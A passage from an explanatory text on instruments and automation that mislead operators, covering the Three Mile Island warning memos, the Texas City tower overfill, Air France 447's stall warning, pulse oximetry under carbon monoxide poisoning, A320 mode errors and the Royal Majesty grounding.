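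On 1 November 1977 Kelly sent a memo to seven people. He proposed that, once injection had started, operators should leave it on until three conditions held:

- the temperature was steady or falling
- the level was rising
- the pressure was at least 1,600 pounds per square inch and rising

Under this rule Frederick would have left the pumps on, because the pressure was falling. Kelly later told the President's Commission that following the rule at Three Mile Island would have made a substantial difference.

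The memo asked its readers for their thoughts, and none of the seven replied. Kelly had not used the company's formal procedure for raising safety concerns. The instructors had reassured him, and he was not certain there was a problem.

Derivan finds a more important weakness in the memo. Kelly wrote that the operator had stopped the injection without regard to the pressure, but he didn't explain that the level had risen because the loop was boiling. He understood this and described it clearly at the hearing. Without that explanation, a reader of the memo could easily conclude that one crew had forgotten to check a second gauge. The danger was that, at any plant of this design, the gauge they did check could rise while the reactor was losing water.

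Only Walters, whose manager had passed him the memo, answered. In a handwritten reply on 10 November, he said that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. He wrote that he assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction in a loss-of-coolant accident, and that the training was based on the same assumption. He also asked what would happen to the reactor vessel if the plant went solid.

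Kelly had just investigated an accident in which pressure and level moved in opposite directions, so he could have corrected Walters. He also saw that Walters's account of the training contradicted what the instructors had said. But he assumed that Walters was confused, and took the problem to Dunn instead of going back to Walters or the instructors.

Dunn wrote to the company's head of licensing on 9 February 1978, calling the matter very serious. After discussions with Walters's department, he sent a revised rule a week later. Operators would keep the injection on for a minimum number of minutes, and could then stop it if the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. This was a better test than the water level because it checked directly for the condition that made the level misleading. Dunn was satisfied, and Kelly thought the problem was solved.

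Walters still had a reasonable objection. If the reactor has been overcooled, the injection pumps start even though nothing is leaking. Leaving them on could fill the system and force open the safety valves. If the valves then failed to close, the plant would have a real leak. Dunn acknowledged the same risk in his testimony.

By then only the minimum running time was in dispute. John Kemeny, who chaired the President's Commission, got Walters to agree that in an overcooled reactor the water would already be more than 50°F below boiling. Walters never told Dunn that he still had doubts. In August 1978 he drafted a memo for his manager to send to Kelly's department, and as far as he knew nobody answered it. When a commissioner asked why he had not felt more urgency, he replied that some things slip through the crack.

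Babcock & Wilcox sent its customers no new instructions before the accident. The President's Commission found that an NRC official had also pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978, and that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. Neither warning reached the utilities.

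### The dispute over operator error

The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. It named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. But it also thought "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier accidents, and held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these.

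Derivan thinks this is still unfair to the operators. He argues that the crews at both plants cut the injection because they were trained to, and that an operator who let the injection pumps fill the system would have failed the Babcock & Wilcox certification exam. He thinks the supplier taught a rule that suited leaks from the loop's pipes without understanding what a leak from the top of the pressurizer would do. He compares the operators to drivers who practised on a simulator that rewards steering the wrong way on ice.

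Part of his complaint is based on a misreading. He writes that the Commission listed operator error as a "fundamental cause", but the Commission, in its discussion of causes, attributes that phrase to other investigations and disagrees with them. He also suspects that the Commission avoided blaming Babcock & Wilcox because of a coming lawsuit and because other plants of the same type were still running. He offers no direct evidence for this, and the Commission did fault the suppliers by name and describe the unheeded memos.

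His claim about the training is much stronger. About a dozen operators at two plants took or accepted the same action, 18 months apart. Davis-Besse's report on its incident did not call the action an error. The NRC's regional office objected, but the report's main author had been in the control room and believed the action was right. Walters's reply to Kelly is the best evidence, because he wrote it 16 months before Three Mile Island, when nobody had an accident to explain away.

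At the hearing, Walters retreated from parts of it. He said that by "the training" he had meant his own training, not the company's courses. He denied that, given what he knew in 1977, it had been appropriate to stop the injection because of the level alone. Counsel then read out his deposition from five days earlier, in which he had agreed that it was appropriate. He still confirmed that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had ever taught operators to let the system go solid under any conditions.

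But Kelly testified that after the accident he read the company's simulator procedures and asked about its drills, and that the instructors routinely showed operators the pressure and the level diverging. Dunn understood that Three Mile Island's own emergency procedures required operators to keep the injection on until the pressure exceeded 1,600 pounds per square inch, which would mean the crew broke a written rule.

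These accounts can be partly reconciled. Operators may have had one instruction to check the pressure and another, which the exam enforced, never to let the system go solid. During a leak from the top of the pressurizer, they could not be sure of obeying both. The President's Commission found that the procedures were very confusing and that operators could read them as calling for the incorrect actions they took. It also found that the utility, its suppliers and the NRC shared the operators' lack of understanding, which is close to the point Derivan accuses it of leaving out.

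Derivan overgeneralizes, though, when he treats everyone at Babcock & Wilcox as having the same misunderstanding. Kelly and Dunn knew that the level could rise during a leak. Walters did not know it until he read Kelly's memo, and he still relied on the old assumption in his reply. The company had the knowledge it needed but failed to get it to the people who wrote instructions for operators.

Training explains the decision to cut the injection better than carelessness does, since both crews made it within minutes and for the same reason. It explains the next two hours less well, because the Davis-Besse operators had the same kind of reactor and the same rule about going solid, yet they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. With only two crews to compare, the difference could come from the people, the plants or luck.

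## Instruments read outside the range in which they hold

The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island was a good guide to how much water was in the reactor only while the rest of the loop held no steam, and the gauge did not show whether steam was present there. Many instruments depend on a condition like this. Operators who have used an instrument only while its condition held may forget the condition, or may never have heard of it.

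### The level transmitter at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For about three hours they pumped liquid in while little or none came out, until the 170-foot tower overflowed. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the level reading in the control room stayed below 100 percent that morning and slowly fell.

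The tower separated raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons, into lighter and heavier products. In normal running only the bottom of the tower holds a deep pool of liquid, so the level transmitter covered just 5 feet, from about 4 to 9 feet above the base:

level in feet = 4 + (0.05 × reading in percent)

A reading of 50 percent meant 6.5 feet and 100 percent meant 9 feet. The scale had no way to show anything higher.

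Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020), in *Texas City Refinery explosion*, identify the transmitter as a torque-tube displacer. In this kind of instrument a heavy cylinder hangs in the liquid from a tube that twists under its weight. The liquid pushes the cylinder upwards, so the tube twists less as the level rises, and the transmitter converts the twist into a percentage. What it really measures is the upward push:

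upward push = submerged volume of the cylinder × weight of the liquid per unit of volume

The instrument's reading gives the level only if the liquid's surface is somewhere along the cylinder and the liquid is as dense as the technicians assumed when they calibrated the instrument. Once liquid covers the cylinder, the submerged volume can't grow, and only a change in density can change the reading. Liquids become less dense as they warm, so the reading on a covered cylinder falls during heating, however much liquid is above it.

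The Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had calibrated the transmitter for the actual density of the liquid at operating temperatures. The fall in the reading from 97 to 78 percent fits this explanation. With the cylinder covered, that drop would mean the liquid had lost about a fifth of its density. Heptane, a similar hydrocarbon, loses nearly that much between room temperature and 300°F, and the liquid returning to the tower from its furnace reached 307°F.

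The actual levels below are the Chemical Safety Board's reconstruction.

| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift stops filling | 99% | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The tower overflowed at 1:14 p.m.

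If the technicians had calibrated the transmitter for the hot liquid, the reading would have stayed at or near 100 percent for hours. It still couldn't have shown whether the liquid was 9 feet deep or 158, but the operators would have seen no sign that the tower was emptying. The short range hid the true height, and the wrong calibration made the reading look like an ordinary level that was falling.

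Texas City is only partly a case of a correct but misleading indicator, because the transmitter responded properly to the push on its cylinder but displayed false levels.

### Why the operator believed the reading

The board operator on the day shift had six years' experience at the controls, including four startups in the previous five years. He expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, as it had before. The written procedure called for a level of 50 percent, but operators usually filled the tower well beyond that. They worried that if the level dropped too far, liquid would stop flowing to the furnace, which could damage its tubes or shut it down.

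He thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's scale. That would have been a sensible rule for an instrument whose reading went to the top of its scale and stayed there, but with this calibration, heating the liquid moved the reading further into the scale as the tower overfilled.

The tower had other level instruments, with different problems:

- *The first high-level alarm worked.* It used the same transmitter and was set at 72 percent. It sounded at 3:09 a.m. and remained active throughout the accident, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point, so they expected it.
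- *The second high-level alarm was broken.* It had its own switch, which should have triggered at 7.9 feet, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it.
- *The sight glass was unreadable.* Dark residue coated the inside of this window onto the liquid, and nobody had been able to use it for several years. Technicians also needed it to calibrate the transmitter properly.

The board operator took the second alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Operations staff did not know that this alarm was set to sound at a level equivalent to about 78 percent on the transmitter. If he had known, the silence would have worried him, because a reading of 97 percent without the second alarm meant that at least one of the two instruments was wrong.

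He could also have worked out the level from the flows. At 10:10 a.m. liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. The tower was 12.5 feet wide inside, so each foot of height held about 920 gallons. Ignoring the trays and connected equipment, an hour's flow would raise the level by about 38 feet. Even after subtracting the 4,100 barrels a day that a faulty meter showed leaving, the level should have risen by about 30 feet an hour. It could have fallen only if a lot of liquid was going somewhere else.

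The control system made this comparison harder than necessary because it displayed the flows in and out on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. The operator also had two other process units to run.

When the operator finally sent liquid out of the tower at 12:59 p.m., the hot outflow passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming liquid. The contents of the tower expanded, so the level kept rising even after the total amount of liquid had begun to fall. Another faulty instrument misled him after the relief valves opened. Because of a damaged float, the high-level alarm on the drum that received their discharge did not sound. He noticed the silence and continued to treat the problem as trapped gas.

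Operators at the refinery had reported before the restart that the tower's transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors decided to repair it afterward because they were short of time. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their checks of the alarms for the same reason.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. Ice crystals had probably blocked the *pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls raised the nose. The aeroplane climbed, lost speed and stalled.

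A wing's *angle of attack* is the angle at which it meets the air. Increasing the angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and lift drops. To recover, the pilot has to reduce the angle by lowering the nose. The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket-like sound. After the automatic protections against stalling have switched off, as they had on this flight, the warning sounds when the highest valid measurement of the angle exceeds a threshold.

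The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough air flowing past them to work reliably. The designers therefore made the computers reject the angle when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, partly to prevent false alarms. If all three speed measurements were below 60 knots, the computers had no valid angle and the stall warning could not sound.

After Air France 447 stalled, it fell at about 10,000 feet a minute, a vertical speed of roughly 100 knots, with its nose above the horizon. The air therefore struck the forward-facing probes steeply from below, and they registered too little pressure. The measured speed could drop below 60 knots, slower than an airliner should ever fly, while the aeroplane was moving much faster.

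| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60 | Sounds briefly twice in the next few seconds |
| 02:10:36 | The left display is valid again, at 223 knots | Silent |
| 02:10:51 | Angle of attack is about 6° and increasing. The copilot selects full thrust and raises the nose | Starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
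| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots | Sounding |
| About 02:11:45 | Angle exceeds 40°. All recorded speeds become invalid | Stops |
| About 02:12:17 | The copilot begins to lower the nose. The angle decreases and the speeds become valid | Returns soon afterwards |
| 02:12:52 to 02:12:57 | The copilot raises the nose | The BEA links a warning to this input |
| 02:13:52 to 02:14:02 | The copilot raises the nose again | The BEA links another warning to this input |
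| 02:14:28 | Recordings end as the aeroplane hits the sea | |

Lowering the nose could bring the warning back as follows:

1. The angle of attack decreased, but stayed far above the stall threshold.
2. Air met the probes more directly, and the measured speed rose above 60 knots.
3. The computers accepted the angle as valid again.
4. The angle was still too high, so the warning sounded.

Raising the nose was the wrong action, but it reversed these steps and silenced the warning. The correct action, lowering the nose, therefore seemed to cause the alarm.

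A pilot who persisted with the right action would have heard the warning for some time. No valid measurement of the angle was below 35° during the rest of the flight, and at low measured speeds the warning's threshold was about 10°. The angle would have had to fall by at least 25° before the warning stopped.

The stall warning was right whenever it sounded, but its silence was misleading. Silence could mean either that the angle of attack was safe or that the computers had no valid reading of it. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the warning was silent whether or not the wing had stalled, so its silence was no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), like the unlit light at Three Mile Island. The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack to check the warning against.

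False speeds probably also cut short the two early warnings. The threshold is higher when the aeroplane's Mach number, its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, is low. When ice made the measured Mach number too low, the threshold jumped to about 10° and the warning stopped, although the BEA calculated that it should have lasted longer. These short bursts may have made the crew doubt the warning when it came back.

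### What the pilots may have perceived

The recorders captured the pilots' words and control movements, but not what they noticed. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that accompanied the stall. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The BEA could not rule out that the crew never identified the stall warning. Alternatively, the copilot who was flying may have heard it and disbelieved it, because he seems to have feared that the aeroplane was going too fast.

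This makes it uncertain whether he learned to associate lowering the nose with the alarm. The warning returned ten times after the long one stopped, and the BEA found a correlation with his nose-up inputs on only two of them. It says that he appears to have reacted to the warning, but he could also have been following the flight director, a set of bars that shows pilots where to point the nose. The bars reappeared for about six seconds from 02:12:52, in a mode set for a climb. They returned at the same moment as the warning because both depended on valid speeds.

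The 60-knot rule also can't explain why the aeroplane stalled, or why nobody responded correctly to the 54 seconds of continuous warning, because it took effect only after both. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to regain control by then, though elsewhere its report allows that an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation might perhaps have done so. The rule's clearest effect was to make the situation harder to understand, including for the captain, who returned to the cockpit seconds before the warning stopped.

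### Pulse oximetry and carbon monoxide

A pulse oximeter, a clip worn on the finger, estimates how much of a patient's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, is carrying oxygen. Carbon monoxide, which fires and faulty boilers give off, binds to the same sites on haemoglobin more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen does and keeps oxygen out. A patient with carbon monoxide poisoning can be dangerously short of oxygen while the oximeter shows a normal figure.

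The oximeter shines red light and infrared light through the finger, usually at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometres, and measures how much comes out on the other side. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, which is why blood low in oxygen looks darker. In the infrared, haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs somewhat more. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but the amount of arterial blood in the finger rises with every heartbeat, so the device uses only the part of the absorption that pulses:

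R = pulsing absorption of red light ÷ pulsing absorption of infrared light

The higher R is, the less oxygen the blood carries. To convert R into a percentage, manufacturers use a curve based on tests in which healthy volunteers breathed air with less and less oxygen while researchers measured samples of their blood. Nearly all of the volunteers' haemoglobin carried either oxygen or nothing, so the curve holds only for blood like theirs.

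Haemoglobin that carries carbon monoxide absorbs red light about as weakly as haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and it absorbs almost no infrared light at 940 nanometres. Rounded textbook values for the absorption of equal amounts are:

| Haemoglobin | Red | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| With oxygen | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Empty | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| With carbon monoxide | 0.06 | about 0 |

Take a patient with oxygen on 78 percent of the haemoglobin, carbon monoxide on 20 percent, and nothing on the remaining 2 percent:

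red = (0.78 × 0.08) + (0.02 × 0.81) + (0.20 × 0.06) = 0.0906

infrared = (0.78 × 0.29) + (0.02 × 0.18) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.2298

R = 0.0906 ÷ 0.2298 = 0.39

In blood without carbon monoxide, an R of 0.39 corresponds to a saturation of 96 percent. The next table compares this patient with a healthy person and with someone who has lost the same amount of oxygen for another reason, such as lung disease.

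| Person | Haemoglobin with oxygen | Empty | With carbon monoxide | R | Displayed saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.33 | 98% |
| Lung disease | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.91 | 78% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 78% | 2% | 20% | 0.39 | 96% |

Real oximeters use measured curves instead of this simplified calculation, so their readings would differ a little. The example still shows why a nurse would respond at once to the patient with lung disease but might be reassured about the poisoned one. The poisoned patient is worse off, because carbon monoxide also makes haemoglobin bind its remaining oxygen more tightly.

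The 96 percent reading is a close estimate of the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, if haemoglobin occupied by carbon monoxide is excluded. That share is 78 parts in 80, or 97.5 percent. The reading misleads a reader who takes it as the share of *all* the haemoglobin, though the two shares are practically the same in people without carbon monoxide in their blood.

A standard blood gas test, a common second check, can reinforce the error. It measures the pressure of the oxygen dissolved in the blood, which stays normal in carbon monoxide poisoning if the lungs are working. Some analysers then calculate the saturation from that pressure, again assuming that there is no carbon monoxide. The two results agree, but this is not evidence against poisoning. To detect it, doctors need a co-oximeter, a laboratory instrument that uses more wavelengths to measure each form of haemoglobin. They will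 ask for that test only if something else makes them suspicious, such as several people from one house arriving with headaches.

### When the danger removes the condition

Each of these readings depended on a condition that the display did not show, and the danger itself broke that condition. Overfilling the tower raised the liquid above the transmitter's cylinder. The stall reduced the measured speed to below 60 knots, and carbon monoxide produced a form of haemoglobin that the oximeter's curve did not account for. An instrument can therefore work reliably in normal use and still fail in the emergency when people most need it. AI models can have a similar weakness on data unlike their training data.

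The cases differ in how easily a designer could have warned the user. On Air France 447 the computers had already rejected the angle of attack, so without any new sensor they could have displayed a message that the stall warning was unavailable. At Texas City the submerged cylinder could not measure how much liquid was above it, and the Chemical Safety Board suggested other instruments, such as a pressure transmitter at the bottom of the tower. An ordinary oximeter measures only one ratio, which cannot separate three forms of haemoglobin, so its users have to learn about the carbon monoxide from another source.

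## Displays whose meaning depends on the automation's mode

The meaning of a number on an automated machine's display can depend on the machine's mode. The operator may have chosen the mode and forgotten it, or the machine may have changed it on its own. In a mode error, the operator reads the number correctly but interprets it as if the machine were in a different mode.

On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots set the autopilot's descent with one knob and read the setting in one window. The digits in the window stood for the flight path angle in degrees in one mode and for vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute in the other. A descent at 3.3 degrees therefore appeared as "-3.3", and a descent at 3,300 feet a minute as "-33".

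### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter 148, an A320 from Lyon, was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The approach called for a descent at 3.3 degrees, as the captain had said in his briefing. The aircraft instead settled into a steady descent of 3,300 feet a minute, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Fifty-eight seconds after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

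Some trigonometry shows how far apart the two settings are:

vertical speed = speed over the ground × tangent of the flight path angle

The aircraft was moving over the ground at about 170 knots, or 17,200 feet a minute.

| Setting | Vertical speed at 170 knots | Flight path angle |
|---|---|---|
| "-3.3" in angle mode | 17,200 × 0.058 = about 990 feet a minute | 3.3° |
| "-33" in vertical speed mode | 3,300 feet a minute | about 11° |

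The official figure for this approach was lower still, about 800 feet a minute, because an aircraft would normally fly it more slowly.

The investigators had to infer the mode from the way the aircraft moved, so they simulated the autopilot in both modes. In angle mode, even the steepest setting the window could show, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The aircraft had descended faster than that, so the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

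They could not establish with certainty why the crew had set 3,300 feet a minute. They rated two explanations as "quite probable":

- The captain believed the autopilot was in angle mode. He had either forgotten to change the mode or pressed an identical button nearby, which changed the units of altitude.
- He knew it was in vertical speed mode but dialled the digits he remembered from the briefing.

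If the pilot of the A320 F-GGED dialled the digits from memory, he was not wrong about the mode, and the most famous mode error in aviation may not strictly have been a mode error. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* states as fact that the crew did not notice the mode, but the investigation did not go that far.

The investigators thought a fault in the control panel "not very probable". Reported incidents suggested that about once in 100,000 flying hours, a crew made a mode mistake of this kind and did not notice it for some time. The only known fault that corrupted a chosen vertical speed had been found in one unit in 1.4 million hours, and such a fault would also have had to produce the figure 3,300 by chance. However, the investigators could not rule out that the mode button did nothing when the captain pressed it, which would explain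 the figure.

The panel did show the mode, but in letters a third the size of the digits. A label on the pilots' main display also showed the mode, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the label to read it. The main display repeated the heading, speed and altitude the pilots had chosen, but not the vertical speed or angle.

The vertical speed indicator showed the aircraft's actual vertical speed. Beyond 2,000 feet a minute, the needle stopped at the end of its scale and a two-digit number appeared there, again in hundreds. At 3,300 feet a minute the number would have been 33, which a hurried pilot expecting 3.3 could have taken as confirmation. The needle and number also turned amber, but neither pilot mentioned this. They were busy lining up with the runway after turning too tightly, and they had only 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320. Twenty-eight seconds before the impact,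 the captain noticed that the aircraft was speeding up and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why.

The investigators criticized the panel but said they could not show that its design had caused the error. In tests before the A320 entered service, observers recorded 97 crew errors on 70 real and simulated flights but found no mode confusion that they could attribute to the cockpit's unfamiliar design. This result is weak evidence that the design was safe, because the surviving documents do not show which modes the test crews used.

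### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993) use the same kind of shared window as an example in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They point out that "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" sound quite different but look almost the same on the display.

Sarter and Woods take their basic account of mode error from the psychologist Donald Norman, who wrote that designers can create such errors by changing how something is done from one mode to another. They regard a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a machine whose rules change with the mode and a person who loses track of the mode.

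Norman's account came from simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user tells them to. An aircraft's automation can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or is about to fly at an unsafe speed. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods call *mode awareness*, the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. A pilot who lacks it can make an error just by failing to step in.

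One example is the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. If the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, the autopilot switched to "open descent" mode, in which the engines went to idle. The pilot apparently triggered this mode without realizing how close the aircraft was to the previous target. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

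To find out how well pilots understood such rules, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45 percent agreed that they still didn't understand some modes and features of the flight management system, the core of the cockpit's automation. The replies included 28 reports of surprise at mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply, so the true percentage could be lower.

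A simulator study then tested what pilots knew by having twenty airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for a living and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training.

Before takeoff, the pilots had to explain how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it was needed. Only one pilot could predict every mode indication that would appear during takeoff. Later, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft's descent to the runway. The signal's symbols disappeared from the display, but some pilots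 took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it.

These figures don't measure how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights. Sarter and Woods built the scenario around known trouble spots, and they only asked the pilots about the aborted takeoff instead of having them perform it. Some pilots said afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Most of the 20 pilots had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

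Because of the contrast between routine and rare tasks, pilots can fly for years without discovering what they don't know. One participant told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." The questionnaire would have missed such gaps, since pilots can report only the ones they know about.

### The *Royal Majesty*

At about midday on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The next night it ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

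The error began 52 minutes into the voyage, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit lost the satellites and switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* describes a brief alarm, which the crew missed as they cleared the harbour, and a small "DR" on the unit's display. The screen still showed latitude and longitude as before, and the officers took them for a satellite position, although the "DR" marked them as an estimate.

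Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current. Over the next 33 hours or so, wind and waves pushed the ship to the west-southwest at an average of about half a knot (17 nautical miles ÷ 33.5 hours). The display did not show this drift. The autopilot steered to keep the estimated position on the planned track, so more accurate steering made the display look more reassuring.

Comparing displays could not reveal the problem either. The autopilot got its position from the GPS unit, so an officer who compared the two positions would have found that they agreed, which showed only that the connection between the devices was working.

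The autopilot also sounded an alarm if the GPS unit's position differed from its own dead-reckoned position by more than a set distance. The crew could set this distance from 10 to 990 metres, and on this voyage it was 200. The check is useful while the GPS unit is receiving satellite signals, because a faulty satellite position will probably disagree with dead reckoning. Once the cable had come loose, though, both positions were dead-reckoned from the same heading and speed. They contained the same error, so they would stay close together however far the ship drifted.

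Their agreement was about equally likely whether the ship was on or off course (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it gave the crew no more evidence of the ship's position than the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island gave operators of the valve's position.

Several other sources did not depend on the GPS antenna:

- *Loran-C.* This navigation system used radio signals from stations on land. As Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) note, the autopilot was connected to a Loran-C unit as well as the GPS unit, but it followed the GPS. At the average rate of drift, the two units would have been a mile apart after about two hours.
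- *Radar.* Once the ship had grounded and the bridge increased the range of the radar, the coast of Nantucket appeared about ten miles to the northwest.
- *People.* Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action. A fishing boat had also tried to call the ship by radio and got no answer.

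The simplest check was against the Loran-C unit, since comparing two sets of coordinates takes less than a minute. After the ship ran aground, the crew used the unit to work out their position.

The GPS unit marked its dead-reckoned positions as invalid in the data it sent the autopilot, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to look for the mark or to detect the change of mode. The NTSB thought the GPS unit's data should also have identified which mode it was in. Its list of contributing factors included inadequate international standards for designing and testing such linked systems and for training the officers who used them.

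### Searching for mode traps before an accident

Designers can look for some of these traps systematically. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann compare how the machine behaves with how the user thinks it behaves, given the task and what the interface shows. They include a pilot's report of an aircraft that climbed past its assigned altitude. The autopilot's altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off, was no longer armed, so the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. It had reached 28,500 feet when a controller asked for its altitude, and only then did the crew notice. The pilot immediately began a descent to 24,000 feet.

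A made-up autopilot, much simpler than a real one, shows how the comparison works. It has four states:

- *Climb*: the aircraft climbs and will level off at the chosen altitude.
- *Capture*: the aircraft is close to that altitude and has begun to level off.
- *Hold*: the aircraft stays at that altitude.
- *Open climb*: the aircraft climbs and will not level off.

The display shows "HOLD" in the hold state and "CLIMB" in the other three. The pilot's simpler model has two states, climbing to the chosen altitude and holding it. In this model, choosing a higher altitude always makes the aircraft climb to it and level off.

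A computer program starts with the machine and the pilot's model in matching states. It applies every possible event to both, then repeats this from each new pair of states until no new pairs appear.

| Machine | Pilot's model | Event | Machine afterwards | Pilot's model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Climbing | Pilot chooses a higher altitude | Climb | Climbing |
| Climb | Climbing | Aircraft gets close to the altitude | Capture | Climbing |
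| Capture | Climbing | Aircraft reaches the altitude | Hold | Holding |
| Hold | Holding | Pilot chooses a higher altitude | Climb | Climbing |
| Capture | Climbing | Pilot chooses a higher altitude | **Open climb** | **Climbing** |

The program flags the last row. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the new altitude, but it will climb past it.

More training alone would not fix this. The display shows "CLIMB" in both the climb and capture states, but the same turn of the knob has different results in each. Even a pilot who knew every rule couldn't tell from this label which one applied. The designers could give the capture state its own label, which would help pilots who noticed it and remembered the rule. They could also make the knob work the same way in both states, which would make the pilot's simple model correct.

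The method can find a rare sequence of events that test flights would probably miss. However, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that such a proof applies to a suitably scaled model of the system. Real systems quickly become too large to check in full. Even ten independent two-way switches have 1,024 combinations. Engineers also have to make assumptions about what the user believes, and the pilots in the simulator study did not all believe the same things.

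In the accidents near Strasbourg and Nantucket, both machines displayed their mode. The A320's window and the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS unit could therefore both pass the check if engineers assumed that users knew everything on the display. The check can prove that a display contains enough information to tell two modes apart, but not that a busy person will read it. For a more demanding check, engineers would assume that the user overlooks the small mode letters, then look for places where this leads to danger. The A320's window would fail, because the digits for a normal approach in one mode set a descent more than three times as fast in the other.

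## Why trained crews keep a wrong diagnosis

A misleading display can explain how a crew forms a wrong belief, but not why they keep it. Within about an hour of the first alarm at Three Mile Island, the operators had learned of deep water in the sump, rising pressure in the containment building and violently shaking pumps, but they still believed the relief valve was shut.

Researchers call this *fixation*. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, whose 2010 edition describes the runaway infusion device, define it by two main criteria:

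- *Persistence.* The wrong judgement or action lasts for some time.
- *Opportunities to revise.* During that time the crew had cues, or could have got them, that would have started a rethink if they had noticed and understood them.

The second criterion helps separate fixation from lack of knowledge. Some of what happened at Three Mile Island does not meet it. Nobody had trained the operators in the dangers of boiling in the loop, so a high neutron count gave them little reason to reconsider their diagnosis. The hot drain pipe is a better candidate for fixation, because its meaning was in their own procedures.

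A fixated crew usually starts with a sensible assessment that fits the early evidence. That assessment brings certain knowledge to mind, which the crew then uses to interpret new evidence. Once somebody points out the right answer, it seems obvious even to the people who missed it.

### Three patterns of fixation

De Keyser and Woods described three patterns in 1990, and examples of all of them are easy to find at Three Mile Island.

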